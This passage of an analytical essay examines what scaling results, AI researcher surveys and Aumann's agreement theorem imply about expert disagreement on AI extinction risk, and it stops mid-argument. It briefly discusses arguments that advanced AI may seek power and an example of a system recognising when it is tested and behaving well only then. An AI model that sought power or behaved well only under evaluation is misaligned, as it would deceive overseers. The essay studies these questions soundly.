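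The results also suggested what kind of AI would arrive, and people read this in opposite ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, stresses that developers grow neural networks rather than design them, so engineers can't inspect what a system is planning, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). An optimist can point out that language models pick up human concepts by learning from human writing, and that making them more obliging can take little effort. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people then preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Yudkowsky's supporters would accept this result but consider it weaker evidence of safety than optimists do, because a system can give pleasing answers without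 having safe goals.

People's estimates of conditional risk therefore depend mostly on arguments. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review one of the most influential, which concludes that under certain assumptions advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. Falling loss makes it more likely that somebody will build such systems, but does little to test those assumptions. AI researchers in general seem to doubt the assumptions more than they doubt rapid progress. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to attain power.

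### What AI researchers concluded

If the scaling results were mainly evidence about arrival, people who saw them should have changed their expected dates much more than their conditional risk. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times, which allows a rough test. It asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Grace and colleagues give the results for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts gathered the next set in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the main figures.

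| Survey | Year by which such AI is 50% likely | Median chance of extinction or similar | Mean chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date moved thirteen years closer, but the median risk estimate didn't change. The same surveys also measured conditional risk, by asking respondents to assume that such AI will exist. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Answers to other conditional questions were also stable. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of such AI, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans by then.

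The 2024 survey fits less well, since the median on the general question doubled while the date moved by only five years. Earlier arrival can't explain the doubling, because the question has no deadline and the researchers as a group already thought such AI more likely than not to arrive at some point, so the chance of arrival could not have doubled. Some of them may have become more pessimistic about what happens afterwards. But people tend to answer in round numbers, and when close to half of them answer 10% or more, a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points. In 2023 between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and in 2024 51% did across all wordings.

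The timing of the change is also hard to explain by shared evidence alone. By the summer of 2022, anyone could read about the scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla, yet the expected date was only one year earlier than it had been in 2016. It moved much earlier over the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Perhaps many researchers hadn't paid much attention to scaling until they could use the products themselves. That seems more likely than that they had expected the earlier results and so had no reason to revise their forecasts.

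In any case, these dates depend on how the question is worded and how the answers are analysed. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about the automation of all occupations rather than all tasks, the 50% date was 2116, almost seventy years later, though the two events seem nearly the same. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that producing a single date also takes several judgement calls about how to fit and combine the answers. The trend toward earlier dates is more reliable than the dates themselves, since the date for all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

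Critics have also questioned who answers the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes researchers who suspect a bias towards alarm, since some of AI Impacts' funders promote effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the method. Only 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A constant bias among respondents would distort the level of concern in every survey, but it wouldn't explain why forecast dates moved while estimates of conditional risk didn't. More seriously, each survey drew a new sample, so the figures can't show how any one researcher's mind changed.

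### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI systems possible, is one of several prominent people who have described changing their minds. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed that. He had also come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can pool what each has learned. International Business Times reports that in September 2026 he called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

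Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, began to warn about catastrophic risk in 2023. He too gives timing as a reason. He and his colleagues had expected AI to take decades or centuries, but he now thinks it might be only a few years away.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy published a long report forecasting when AI would transform the world, with a median of about 2050. In August 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, partly because of observations, such as the progress of language models, and partly because she had rethought the question. For example, she had decided that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the world, a lower bar than the one she had used before. Crediting the whole ten-year shift to the scaling results would therefore overstate what they showed.

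Paul Christiano was already among the more worried researchers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. This claim, too, is largely about timing.

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, saw the same results, but in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. He argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and an ability to plan, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. But he expects machines to surpass people eventually, so his low estimate of the risk rests mainly on the conditional term. He says that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build systems whose objectives keep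 them under control.

Hinton's and Bengio's alarm is good evidence that selection into the safety field doesn't account for all concern about AI. Both had spent decades in mainstream AI research and had little professional reason to turn against it. But famous converts are a badly skewed sample, because the news covers scientists who become alarmed, not those who read the same papers and remain unconcerned. The scaling results also settle little by themselves, as LeCun's disagreement shows. He has as much expertise as Hinton and Bengio and a very similar background, and he disagrees with them most about a question on which the results provide little evidence.

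### Worried before the evidence

Many people in AI safety were worried long before 2020, so the scaling results can't be what convinced them. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience, appeared in 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of several groups of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. The experts also saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

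The arguments have changed as well. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three features of Bostrom's case: the danger comes from misalignment, AI capabilities jump suddenly, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. Christiano and Grace later dropped the sudden jump and argued that people could lose control of the future even if progress was gradual. Other writers proposed dangers unrelated to misalignment. If a group keeps its conclusion after replacing its reasons, a critic may suspect that it settled on the conclusion before it had the reasons.

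An example with invented numbers illustrates the suspicion. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%, and an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises her credence to 20%. She then finds a flaw in the argument and should go back to 6%. If she learns of a new and equally strong argument, she can justifiably return to 20%. But if people who were already convinced went looking for a replacement, the new argument might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would take her to just under 9%. If she stays at 20% throughout, she has failed to account for losing the old argument.

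The field's most popular argument changed partly because the old and new arguments often came from different people. Such a change can happen without any member changing their reasons, because new members bring their own. This means individuals need not have been dogmatic, but it also makes their agreement look more like a coalition of people with different reasons than a common response to one body of evidence.

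The new arguments no longer assume a sudden jump. An argument that doesn't need this assumption is stronger than one that does, provided that it reaches the same conclusion. But gradual progress gives people more chances to notice failures while they are small and to correct them. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pressed this point in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). So a person who stops assuming a jump should usually lower her estimate of the conditional risk somewhat, even if she still thinks the problem is serious.

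Some of the field may have done this, which would help to explain why Bensinger's 2021 survey found fewer high estimates than he had predicted. The conclusion that stayed fixed, that the danger deserves attention, is compatible with a wide range of estimates. The newer arguments also did reasonably well afterwards. Christiano and Grace had stopped relying on a sudden jump before Kaplan and colleagues published their smooth curves, so they weren't adjusting their case to fit those results. However, one commenter on Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* noted that fears of an AI arms race still assume a version of the jump, since they require capabilities to grow fast enough to reward whoever moves first.

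Early worry is also compatible with responding to the evidence. Suppose that in 2015 someone put the chance of very capable AI this century at 0.4 and the conditional risk at 0.5, for a total of 20%. If scaling had stalled in 2020, she might have halved the chance of arrival, and her total would have dropped to 10%. In fact scaling kept working, and her total rose towards 40%. She would have thought the danger serious in either case because of the 0.5, which came from arguments she had read before anyone trained GPT-3.

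## What Aumann's agreement theorem proves

The merging theorem is about people who watch the same stream of evidence. Researchers also learn from one another's conclusions, often without seeing everything that led to them. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proved a theorem about people in this position: if two people start from the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then the posteriors are equal.

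Aumann's theorem requires two conditions, a common prior and common knowledge, and both are more demanding than they sound. A popular summary that rational people cannot agree to disagree leaves them out.

### Common knowledge and common priors

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduces common knowledge with an old puzzle in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). In his simplest version, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows that she is. Neither knows the first time, but both know when the teacher asks again.

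Both children could already see that somebody was muddy. But neither knew that the other could see it, because her own forehead might have been clean. The announcement made it common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each child could then reason that if her own forehead had been clean, the other would have answered yes the first time.

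Aumann's model begins with a list of possible states of the world. Each person has an information partition, which divides the list into groups that don't overlap. The person learns which group contains the true state but can't distinguish between the states in that group. Two people have a common prior if they agree on the probability of each state before learning anything.

Suppose someone draws a card from nine cards numbered 1 to 9, and the question is whether it is a 3 or a 4. Nora and Sam agree that each card is equally likely. They each receive a different clue:

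- Nora learns whether the card is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}.
- Sam learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}.

Both know how the clues work, but neither sees the other's clue. The card is a 1, so Nora knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and her credence that it is a 3 or a 4 is 1/3. Sam knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his credence that it is a 3 or a 4 is 1/2.

They can even work out each other's credence before they speak. Nora knows that Sam's clue must be {1, 2, 3, 4}. Sam doesn't know whether Nora's clue is {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, but her credence would be 1/3 either way. So both know they disagree, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. But their credences are not common knowledge, because Sam doesn't know that Nora knows his. He can't rule out a 4, and if the card were a 4, Nora would know only that it was 4, 5 or 6, so she couldn't tell whether his credence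 was 1/2 or 0.

Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues (2023) emphasize in *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World* that no finite chain of "she knows that he knows", however long, is enough for the theorem.

Finding out what is common knowledge doesn't require checking an endless chain. The procedure starts with Nora's group that contains the true state, adds all of Sam's groups that overlap it, then adds all of Nora's groups that overlap the result, and continues until nothing new comes in. An event is common knowledge if it happens in every state in the final set, M. In the card example, the set grows from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2, 3, 4}, then to the first six cards, the first eight, and finally all nine. Before they speak, the only thing they commonly know about the card is that it is one of the nine.

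### The proof

Suppose it is common knowledge that Nora's credence in some event A is q and Sam's is r. The set M consists of several of Nora's groups, N₁, N₂ and so on, each of which lies entirely inside it. Her credence must be q in every one of them, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge that her credence was q. So for each group,

P(A and Nᵢ) = q × P(Nᵢ)

Adding these equations for all of her groups in M gives

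P(A and M) = q × P(M)

So q is P(A given M), the probability of A for someone who knows only that the true state is in M. M also consists of several of Sam's groups, so r is P(A given M) by the same steps. Therefore q = r.

If Nora would have the same credence whichever of the groups in M she was in, then her average credence across M is that same number. The same goes for Sam, and both averages equal the probability of A given M. The proof needs common knowledge so that both average over the same set, and a common prior so that both use the same probabilities. If their priors differed, q and r would be two people's probabilities for A given M, and they could be unequal.

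### Agreement through conversation

The theorem applies to people whose opinions are already common knowledge, but it doesn't explain how they become so. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis addressed this in 1982 with a result they recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). When two people have a common prior and there are finitely many states, they will eventually agree if they take turns announcing their credences, even without giving reasons.

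The card example comes from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, where both people announce their credences at the same time. If Nora and Sam take turns instead, the conversation goes as follows:

| Speaker | Credence announced | What the announcement rules out | Cards still possible for someone who has heard only the announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, since she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
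| Sam | 1/2 | 5 and 6, since he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Nora | 1/3 | 4, since she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Sam | 1/3 | nothing more | 1 to 3 |

Nora's first announcement doesn't change Sam's credence, because he already knew that the card wasn't above 4. After Sam replies, Nora repeats her credence of 1/3. If the card had been a 4, his reply would have ruled out 5 and 6 for her, and she would have become certain. Sam can therefore rule out a 4, and his own credence falls to 1/3.

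A conversation like this has to end because every informative announcement splits at least one group of states that the listener couldn't tell apart, and with finitely many states there can be only finitely many splits.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite series of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation that ends in agreement. The one exception is that if somebody claims to be certain, the other person must agree at once. In one of their examples, two people take turns saying 1/4, four times in all, and then both switch to 3/4. In another, one person keeps saying 3/4 and the other 1/4, until the second person suddenly switches to 3/4. So an observer who has only a transcript of two researchers' estimates can't tell whether they are ignoring each other, and can't assume that a number they agree on today will be their final one.

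### Results with weaker assumptions

Strict common knowledge is rare outside puzzles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* notes that several theorists have developed less demanding versions. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed one in 1989. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to the claim that everyone does this, and so on. They proved that if two people have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors can differ by at most 2(1 − p). The largest possible gap is 2 percentage points if p is 99% and 40 points if p is 80%, so the result guarantees close agreement only when people are very sure of one another's opinions.

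In 2013 Ziv Hellman relaxed the other condition, that the two people have the same prior. He showed that if their priors are nearly the same, by a suitable measure of distance, then posteriors that are common knowledge must be nearly the same too. A small gap in percentage points before any evidence isn't enough, because a public result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would move two people who start at 0.1% and 1% to about 50% and 91%.

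A further worry is that people might have to exchange everything they know in order to agree, which would take far too long. Aaronson expected to prove this and found the opposite. His paper *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) shows that two Bayesians with a common prior will, with probability at least 1 − δ, agree to within ε after a number of messages proportional to

1 / (δε²)

The two people need on the order of 1,000 messages to have a 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 percentage points. Halving the permitted gap to 5 points quadruples that number. The number of messages doesn't depend on how much the two people know.

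The reason is that disagreements between such people should be impossible to predict. After Nora first says 1/3, an onlooker who has heard only that announcement knows that the card is one of the first six. Sam will say 1/2 if it is one of the first four and 0 if it is a 5 or a 6, so the onlooker should expect 1/3 on average, which is what Nora said. The onlooker can't predict whether Sam's number will be higher or lower than hers. Each credence therefore moves like a random walk. As long as the two people are likely to be at least ε apart, the next message is likely to move one of them by about ε, up or down. But a credence has to stay between 0 and 1, and a random walk with steps of that size usually reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps. As Aaronson notes, the argument guarantees only that they probably agree at some point, and they could disagree again afterward.

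*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) does without both the common prior and Bayes' rule. In its example, a doctor and a computer model estimate patients' chances of having some condition. They have different information: the model has learned from far more patients, but only the doctor can feel how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, they exchange estimates until they agree, and later find out whether the patient has the condition. The main requirement is a form of calibration. For instance, among the patients for whom the model estimated 70% just after the doctor estimated 50%, about 70% should turn out to have the condition. The doctor's estimates have to meet the same standard.

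If both do, and there are enough patients, they agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 1/(δε²) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound under much weaker assumptions. Their final estimates are also more accurate, on average, than either's starting estimates. If they only need to agree on a treatment, and announce the one they favour instead of a probability, 1/(δε) rounds are enough, where ε now measures how much worse one treatment may be than another. With δ and ε both at 10%, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. The results extend to larger groups without any member having to speak more often.

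### Four hidden assumptions

Suppose some scientists had a similar education and have argued with one another for decades. They know one another's opinions and still disagree. If Aumann's theorem applies to them, either some of them are irrational or they never had a common prior, and theorists have used this as an argument that rational people's priors must often differ. The philosopher Harvey Lederman thinks that the argument fails. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his one-sentence statement of the theorem leaves out. The two people must have common knowledge that:

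- a particular prior is the one they share;
- each of them updates by Bayes' rule;
- anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- each of them has updated only on true propositions.

Lederman shows that disagreement becomes possible if any one of these is not common knowledge, even if it is true.

His simplest example has six possible states, numbered 1 to 6, and two people called Evens and Odds. Evens has a prior on which all six states are equally likely. She learns whether the state is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}, so her credence that its number is even is always 1/2. Odds learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. In states 1 to 3 he has the same prior as Evens, so his credence is 1/3. In states 4 to 6 he has a different prior, which makes state 5 four times as likely as any other, so his credence is again 1/3. With Evens's prior it would be 2/3 in those states.

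Suppose the true state is 1. Evens and Odds have the same prior and both follow Bayes' rule. It is common knowledge that her credence is 1/2 and his is 1/3, because these are their credences in every state. If it had been common knowledge that both considered all six states equally likely, his announcement of 1/3 would have ruled out the higher-numbered states, and after her reply they would have agreed on 1/2. But Odds would say 1/3 whatever the state was, so Evens learns nothing from his announcement. He knows that they share a prior, but he doesn't know that Evens knows it, because in state 3, which he can't rule out, she would think that the state might be 4 and that his prior might differ from hers.

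Lederman has a similar example for each of the other assumptions:

| What is not common knowledge | The two people | Their credences |
|---|---|---|
| Which prior they share | Evens and Odds | 1/2 and 1/3 |
| That both update by Bayes' rule | Diotima and Arnheim | 1/2 and 1/3 |
| That people know what they know | Clarisse and Walter | 1/2 and 5/8 |
| That both have updated only on truths | Yes and Maybe | 1 and less than 1 |

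Diotima updates correctly in the true state, but she would have made a mistake in some of the states that Arnheim can't rule out. As a result, her credence is the same in every state, so he can't learn anything from it.

Clarisse judges the size of a rectangle from a distance and can't detect differences smaller than 0.6 centimetres. A height of 10 centimetres looks the same to her as 10.5, and 10.5 looks the same as 11, but she can tell 10 from 11. The groups of heights she can't tell apart therefore overlap instead of being separate, so the averaging step in Aumann's proof no longer works.

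The last example is the closest to ordinary life. One agent, Yes, is certain of something that happens to be true. The other, Maybe, has no false beliefs either, but thinks Yes might have made a mistake. Each knows exactly what the other believes, and neither has a reason to change their mind. This can't happen in Aumann's model, because agents there learn only truths, and they all know this.

Lederman concludes that public disagreement between well-informed people doesn't prove that they have different priors. In one of his examples, two people have common knowledge that they share a prior but still disagree, because they don't have common knowledge of which prior it is. Researchers who trained together could easily be in that position. Lederman admits that his examples with only a few states feel artificial. In practice, a person is usually unsure about a whole range of priors a colleague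 might have, not just two. But his conclusion doesn't depend on how common these particular cases are.

### Which assumptions researchers meet

Safety researchers know a fair amount about one another's opinions. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, have debated AI risk in public, and each knows roughly what the other thinks. But most researchers in the field have never published an estimate, and the published estimates of "doom" often refer to different events.

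Most researchers probably try to be honest and to respond sensibly to evidence. The theorem also requires them to be sure that their colleagues do, and that their colleagues are sure of it in turn. In a young field where people dispute many results, researchers can often reasonably suspect that a colleague has relied on a flawed experiment.

The common prior is probably the hardest condition to meet. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". This holds only if the two people would believe the same thing given the same information. As Aaronson explains, Cowen and Hanson argue that they should, because a reasonable person's prior should allow for the possibility of having been born as somebody else. Her upbringing and temperament then count as further information, and what remains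 is a prior that everyone ought to share. A permissivist about rational belief would reject this argument. Even if it is right, it shows what priors researchers ought to have, not which ones they do have. Similar training may bring their priors closer together, but the field may also have recruited people who already thought alike. In that case, its members could meet the theorem's conditions and agree for reasons that have little to do with AI.

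The way researchers disagree also suggests that they don't meet all the conditions. Anyone who hears Christiano's latest estimate can predict that Yudkowsky's next one will be higher, which would be impossible if they were like Nora and Sam. People rarely swap positions in public debates about AI risk, whereas Aaronson says he often sees mathematicians argue at a blackboard and then, five minutes later, argue just as fiercely for each other's original positions.

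The conditions that Collina and colleagues set are more realistic for short-term questions, such as how well the next model will do on a particular test. Researchers can make many such forecasts, learn the results within months and check whether their probabilities were calibrated. Two researchers with very different priors could come to agree about these questions and have good reason to trust the answer. They can't calibrate their estimates of human extinction this way.

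## What agreement results do and do not allow one to infer

Aumann's theorem starts from assumptions about two people and concludes that they agree. In debates about AI risk, people usually see that a group agrees and want to know whether its members are rational or well informed, or see that two groups disagree and want to know which should change its view. The theorem doesn't settle these questions without further premises, some of which are false.

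### "They agree, so they are rational"

1. Rational people with a common prior and common knowledge of one another's opinions agree.
2. Safety researchers agree that AI poses a serious risk.
3. Therefore, safety researchers are rational.

Inferring good reasoning from agreement reverses the theorem, since people can also agree for bad reasons. Suppose two people each give a claim a 20% probability, then read about a test result with a likelihood ratio of 6. Both find the result so alarming that they respond as if the ratio were 36. Because they make the same mistake, they both end up at 90%, though the evidence supports only 60%.

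People can also reach agreement by imitating one another. In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly replaces her estimate with an average of her own and her neighbours'. If three people start at 10%, 30% and 80% and give everyone equal weight, all three are at 40% after one round, whatever the truth is. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, point out that people who follow this rule ignore how their neighbours' information is connected.

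Agreement can be some evidence of rationality. If careful reasoners in the field's position would have agreed with probability 90% and careless ones with probability 60%, the likelihood ratio in favor of careful reasoning is 1.5. But people who train together, read the same work and often talk to one another would probably agree on much even if they reasoned badly, so the true ratio may be close to 1.

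### "They agree, so they have pooled what they know"

1. Rational people with a common prior learn from one another's estimates until they agree.
2. The members of some group are rational, have a common prior and agree.
3. Therefore, their shared estimate reflects everything they know between them.

Suppose Nora and Sam, from the card example, each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Whether Nora sees heads or tails, the probability that Sam's coin matches hers is 1/2. She therefore says 1/2 in either case, and Sam learns nothing from her answer. She learns nothing from his for the same reason. They meet every condition of Aumann's theorem and can go on saying 1/2 forever, although they would know at once whether the coins matched if they told each other what they had seen. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus.

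Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found that such cases cannot arise when the two people's clues are substitutes, meaning that each clue is worth less to someone who already has the other. In their main result, a clue's value is how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate.

The coins do not meet this condition. Suppose instead that a training method has an even chance of being dangerous, and Nora and Sam each see the result of a different test of it. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent.

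| Clues | Expected squared error with neither clue | With one clue | With both clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two tests | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Two clues are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two tests for the same disease are an example, since the second might be worth only about half as much as the first. Two fair coin flips are not substitutes when the question is whether they match, because seeing one flip is worthless by itself and seeing the second then settles the question. "Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals", by Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, assumes that clues remain substitutes throughout a conversation, however far the announcements have narrowed down what each person might have seen. Under that assumption, two people who are close to agreement must also be close to the estimate they would reach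 by sharing all their evidence.

Kong and Schoenebeck independently proved a similar result for groups of any size. They assume that the members' clues are independent once the outcome is given, as the two test results are. If, after some discussion, each member's clue alone would add at most a small amount of information, ε, about the outcome, then all n clues together would add at most nε, so the group can't have much unused knowledge.

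In these results, two people agree only if their estimates would be close, on average, across all the clues they might have received. Giving the same number in one case is not enough. For example, if both tests find danger, Nora and Sam each begin by saying 80%, but each can then infer what the other saw, and both move to 94%.

The coin example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If both coins landed heads 51% of the time, Nora would say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, and Sam could work out what she had seen. But she would have to state her estimate precisely, and he would have to treat the last digit as meaningful. Researchers who put a risk at "about 50%" don't communicate that precisely, so a false consensus may be more common in practice than the theory suggests.

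Some evidence about AI also resembles the coins more than the tests. Suppose one team finds out whether an AI system can recognize when it is being tested, and another finds out whether it behaves well in tests. The ability to recognize tests may reveal little about danger by itself, but it makes good behaviour in tests much less reassuring. If each team reports only a probability of catastrophe to a survey, the survey's readers cannot combine the two findings.

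People who have pooled their information may still be wrong. Frongillo and colleagues call two people's beliefs "accurate" when they are close to what the two would believe if they shared everything they knew. Two researchers who rely on the same flawed experiment can easily meet this standard, because neither has information the other lacks.

How close two estimates are also depends on the measure. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of two people who put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and one in ten billion. The squared difference is tiny, but the first person has far more reason to take precautions. Their result also holds for measures that treat this as a large disagreement.

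### "They disagree with outsiders, so someone is irrational"

1. Rational people have a common prior.
2. Honest, rational people with a common prior can't knowingly disagree.
3. Safety researchers and their critics knowingly disagree.
4. Therefore, somebody on at least one side is irrational or dishonest.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) defend a related conclusion about disagreement in general. In their example, John and Mary see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer Chevrolet. Mary has no good reason to favour her impression just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them should give her impression more weight.

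Cowen and Hanson argue that the second premise holds even if one relaxes many of Aumann's assumptions. For instance, John and Mary needn't know each other's exact estimates of the car's age, as long as they have common knowledge that John's is at least as high as Mary's. The averaging step in Aumann's proof shows that their estimates have the same average over the states consistent with their common knowledge. Since John's estimate is never lower than Mary's in those states, the two estimates must be equal in each of them.

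Limited ability to calculate doesn't easily excuse disagreement either. In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (2003), Hanson considers people who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the calculations. If they agree that their estimates pass certain simple consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about the size of somebody's average error. Private information about the world doesn't help settle that second disagreement, so differences in information can't be the underlying cause of the first.

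Cowen and Hanson accept that they need common priors. They ask whether people live up to their own standards, rather than deciding which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break rules of good reasoning that they expect others to follow, which doesn't require anyone to be lying.

In "Are Disagreements Honest?", Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson say they think most people have self-favouring priors, which lead them to believe without much evidence that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People readily criticize such self-regard in others. A person can't inherit detailed opinions on every subject, but an inherited tendency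 to trust herself, combined with chance differences in mood and experience, could produce endless disagreements.

Overconfidence probably explains part of the dispute about AI, in which each side can readily explain why the other is biased. But the surveys show only that many people overrate themselves, which doesn't establish that overconfidence explains any particular disagreement. People can also have good evidence about who reasons better on some question. For example, Mary has such evidence if she and John disagree about a distant object and she knows he is short-sighted.

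Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues more directly for common priors. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose Ada's credence is 80% and Ben's is 20%, and that they attribute the difference to their priors. Hanson supposes that each could have held beliefs at an earlier stage, before knowing which prior nature would assign to whom. He calls these beliefs a pre-prior and proposes a condition called pre-rationality:

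pre-prior probability of an event, given everyone's priors = own prior probability of that event

Ada's pre-prior must make an infinite universe 80% likely given the priors she and Ben actually have, and 20% likely if their priors had been swapped. So she can't believe that a swap was equally likely whatever the size of the universe. She has to believe that her prior tracks the truth, and that Ben's does so only to the extent that it varies with hers.

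Ordinary explanations of why people differ don't support such a belief. A person's inherited temperament, for example, doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. If a safety researcher is more worried than a critic only because she was born gloomier, pre-rationality implies that she shouldn't keep the extra worry.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes Hanson's argument as "not clearly right", though worth careful thought. One difficulty is that the pre-rationality condition covers priors a person might have had as well as the one she has. Someone might admit that if she had grown up in the Middle Ages, she would have started out believing in witches. To be pre-rational, she would have to think witches are more likely to exist in the case where she has that prior, but most people would say she would have been wrong. If the condition applied only to actual priors, Ada could believe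 that nature assigned the priors at random and that the universe is probably infinite anyway, while Ben could believe the opposite.

Other economists reject the demand for common priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists allow people to have their own tastes but not their own probabilities, even though the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. The comparison has limits, because someone who puts the risk from AI at 90% thinks that someone who puts it at 1% is mistaken, whereas a tea drinker doesn't think coffee drinkers are mistaken.

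Morris also argued that public disagreement between apparently rational people counts against common priors, an argument Lederman criticizes. Cowen and Hanson start from much the same theorem and observation, but question the people's rationality instead of the assumption of common priors. But Lederman notes that if scientists who have spent decades debating a theory aren't rational, it is unclear who is.

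In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023), first published in 1998, Faruk Gul objects that it is unclear what a common prior would be. In many disputes, the parties have always had private information. If the prior is only a mathematical device for representing their current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, the earlier stage at which they supposedly agreed means nothing. Gul considers it distinctly un-Bayesian to treat that stage as real instead.

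Aumann replied that the common prior assumption expresses the principle that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only." This principle doesn't require that everyone was once ignorant, but it restates the claim Morris denies and gives him little reason to accept it. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, argues that Aumann's defence is purely formal and that it is hard to give the assumption any substantive meaning.

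Later results gave the common prior assumption a meaning in terms of current beliefs. In models with finitely many states, people's beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when they can't arrange a bet among themselves that they would all expect to profit from, whatever each had learned. So someone who rejects common priors has to accept that rational people could knowingly bet against each other, each expecting to profit, which is not obviously absurd. As *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* emphasizes, rejecting common priors also doesn't make every pattern of belief acceptable.

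The first premise is therefore nearly as controversial as the uniqueness thesis White defended. A permissivist can accept Aumann's theorem and still think a worried researcher and an unworried critic are both rational.

### "Informed outsiders disagree, so insiders should move towards them"

1. Rational people who know each other's opinions don't go on disagreeing.
2. Many well-informed people outside the safety field think the risk is lower than its members do.
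3. Therefore, safety researchers should lower their estimates.

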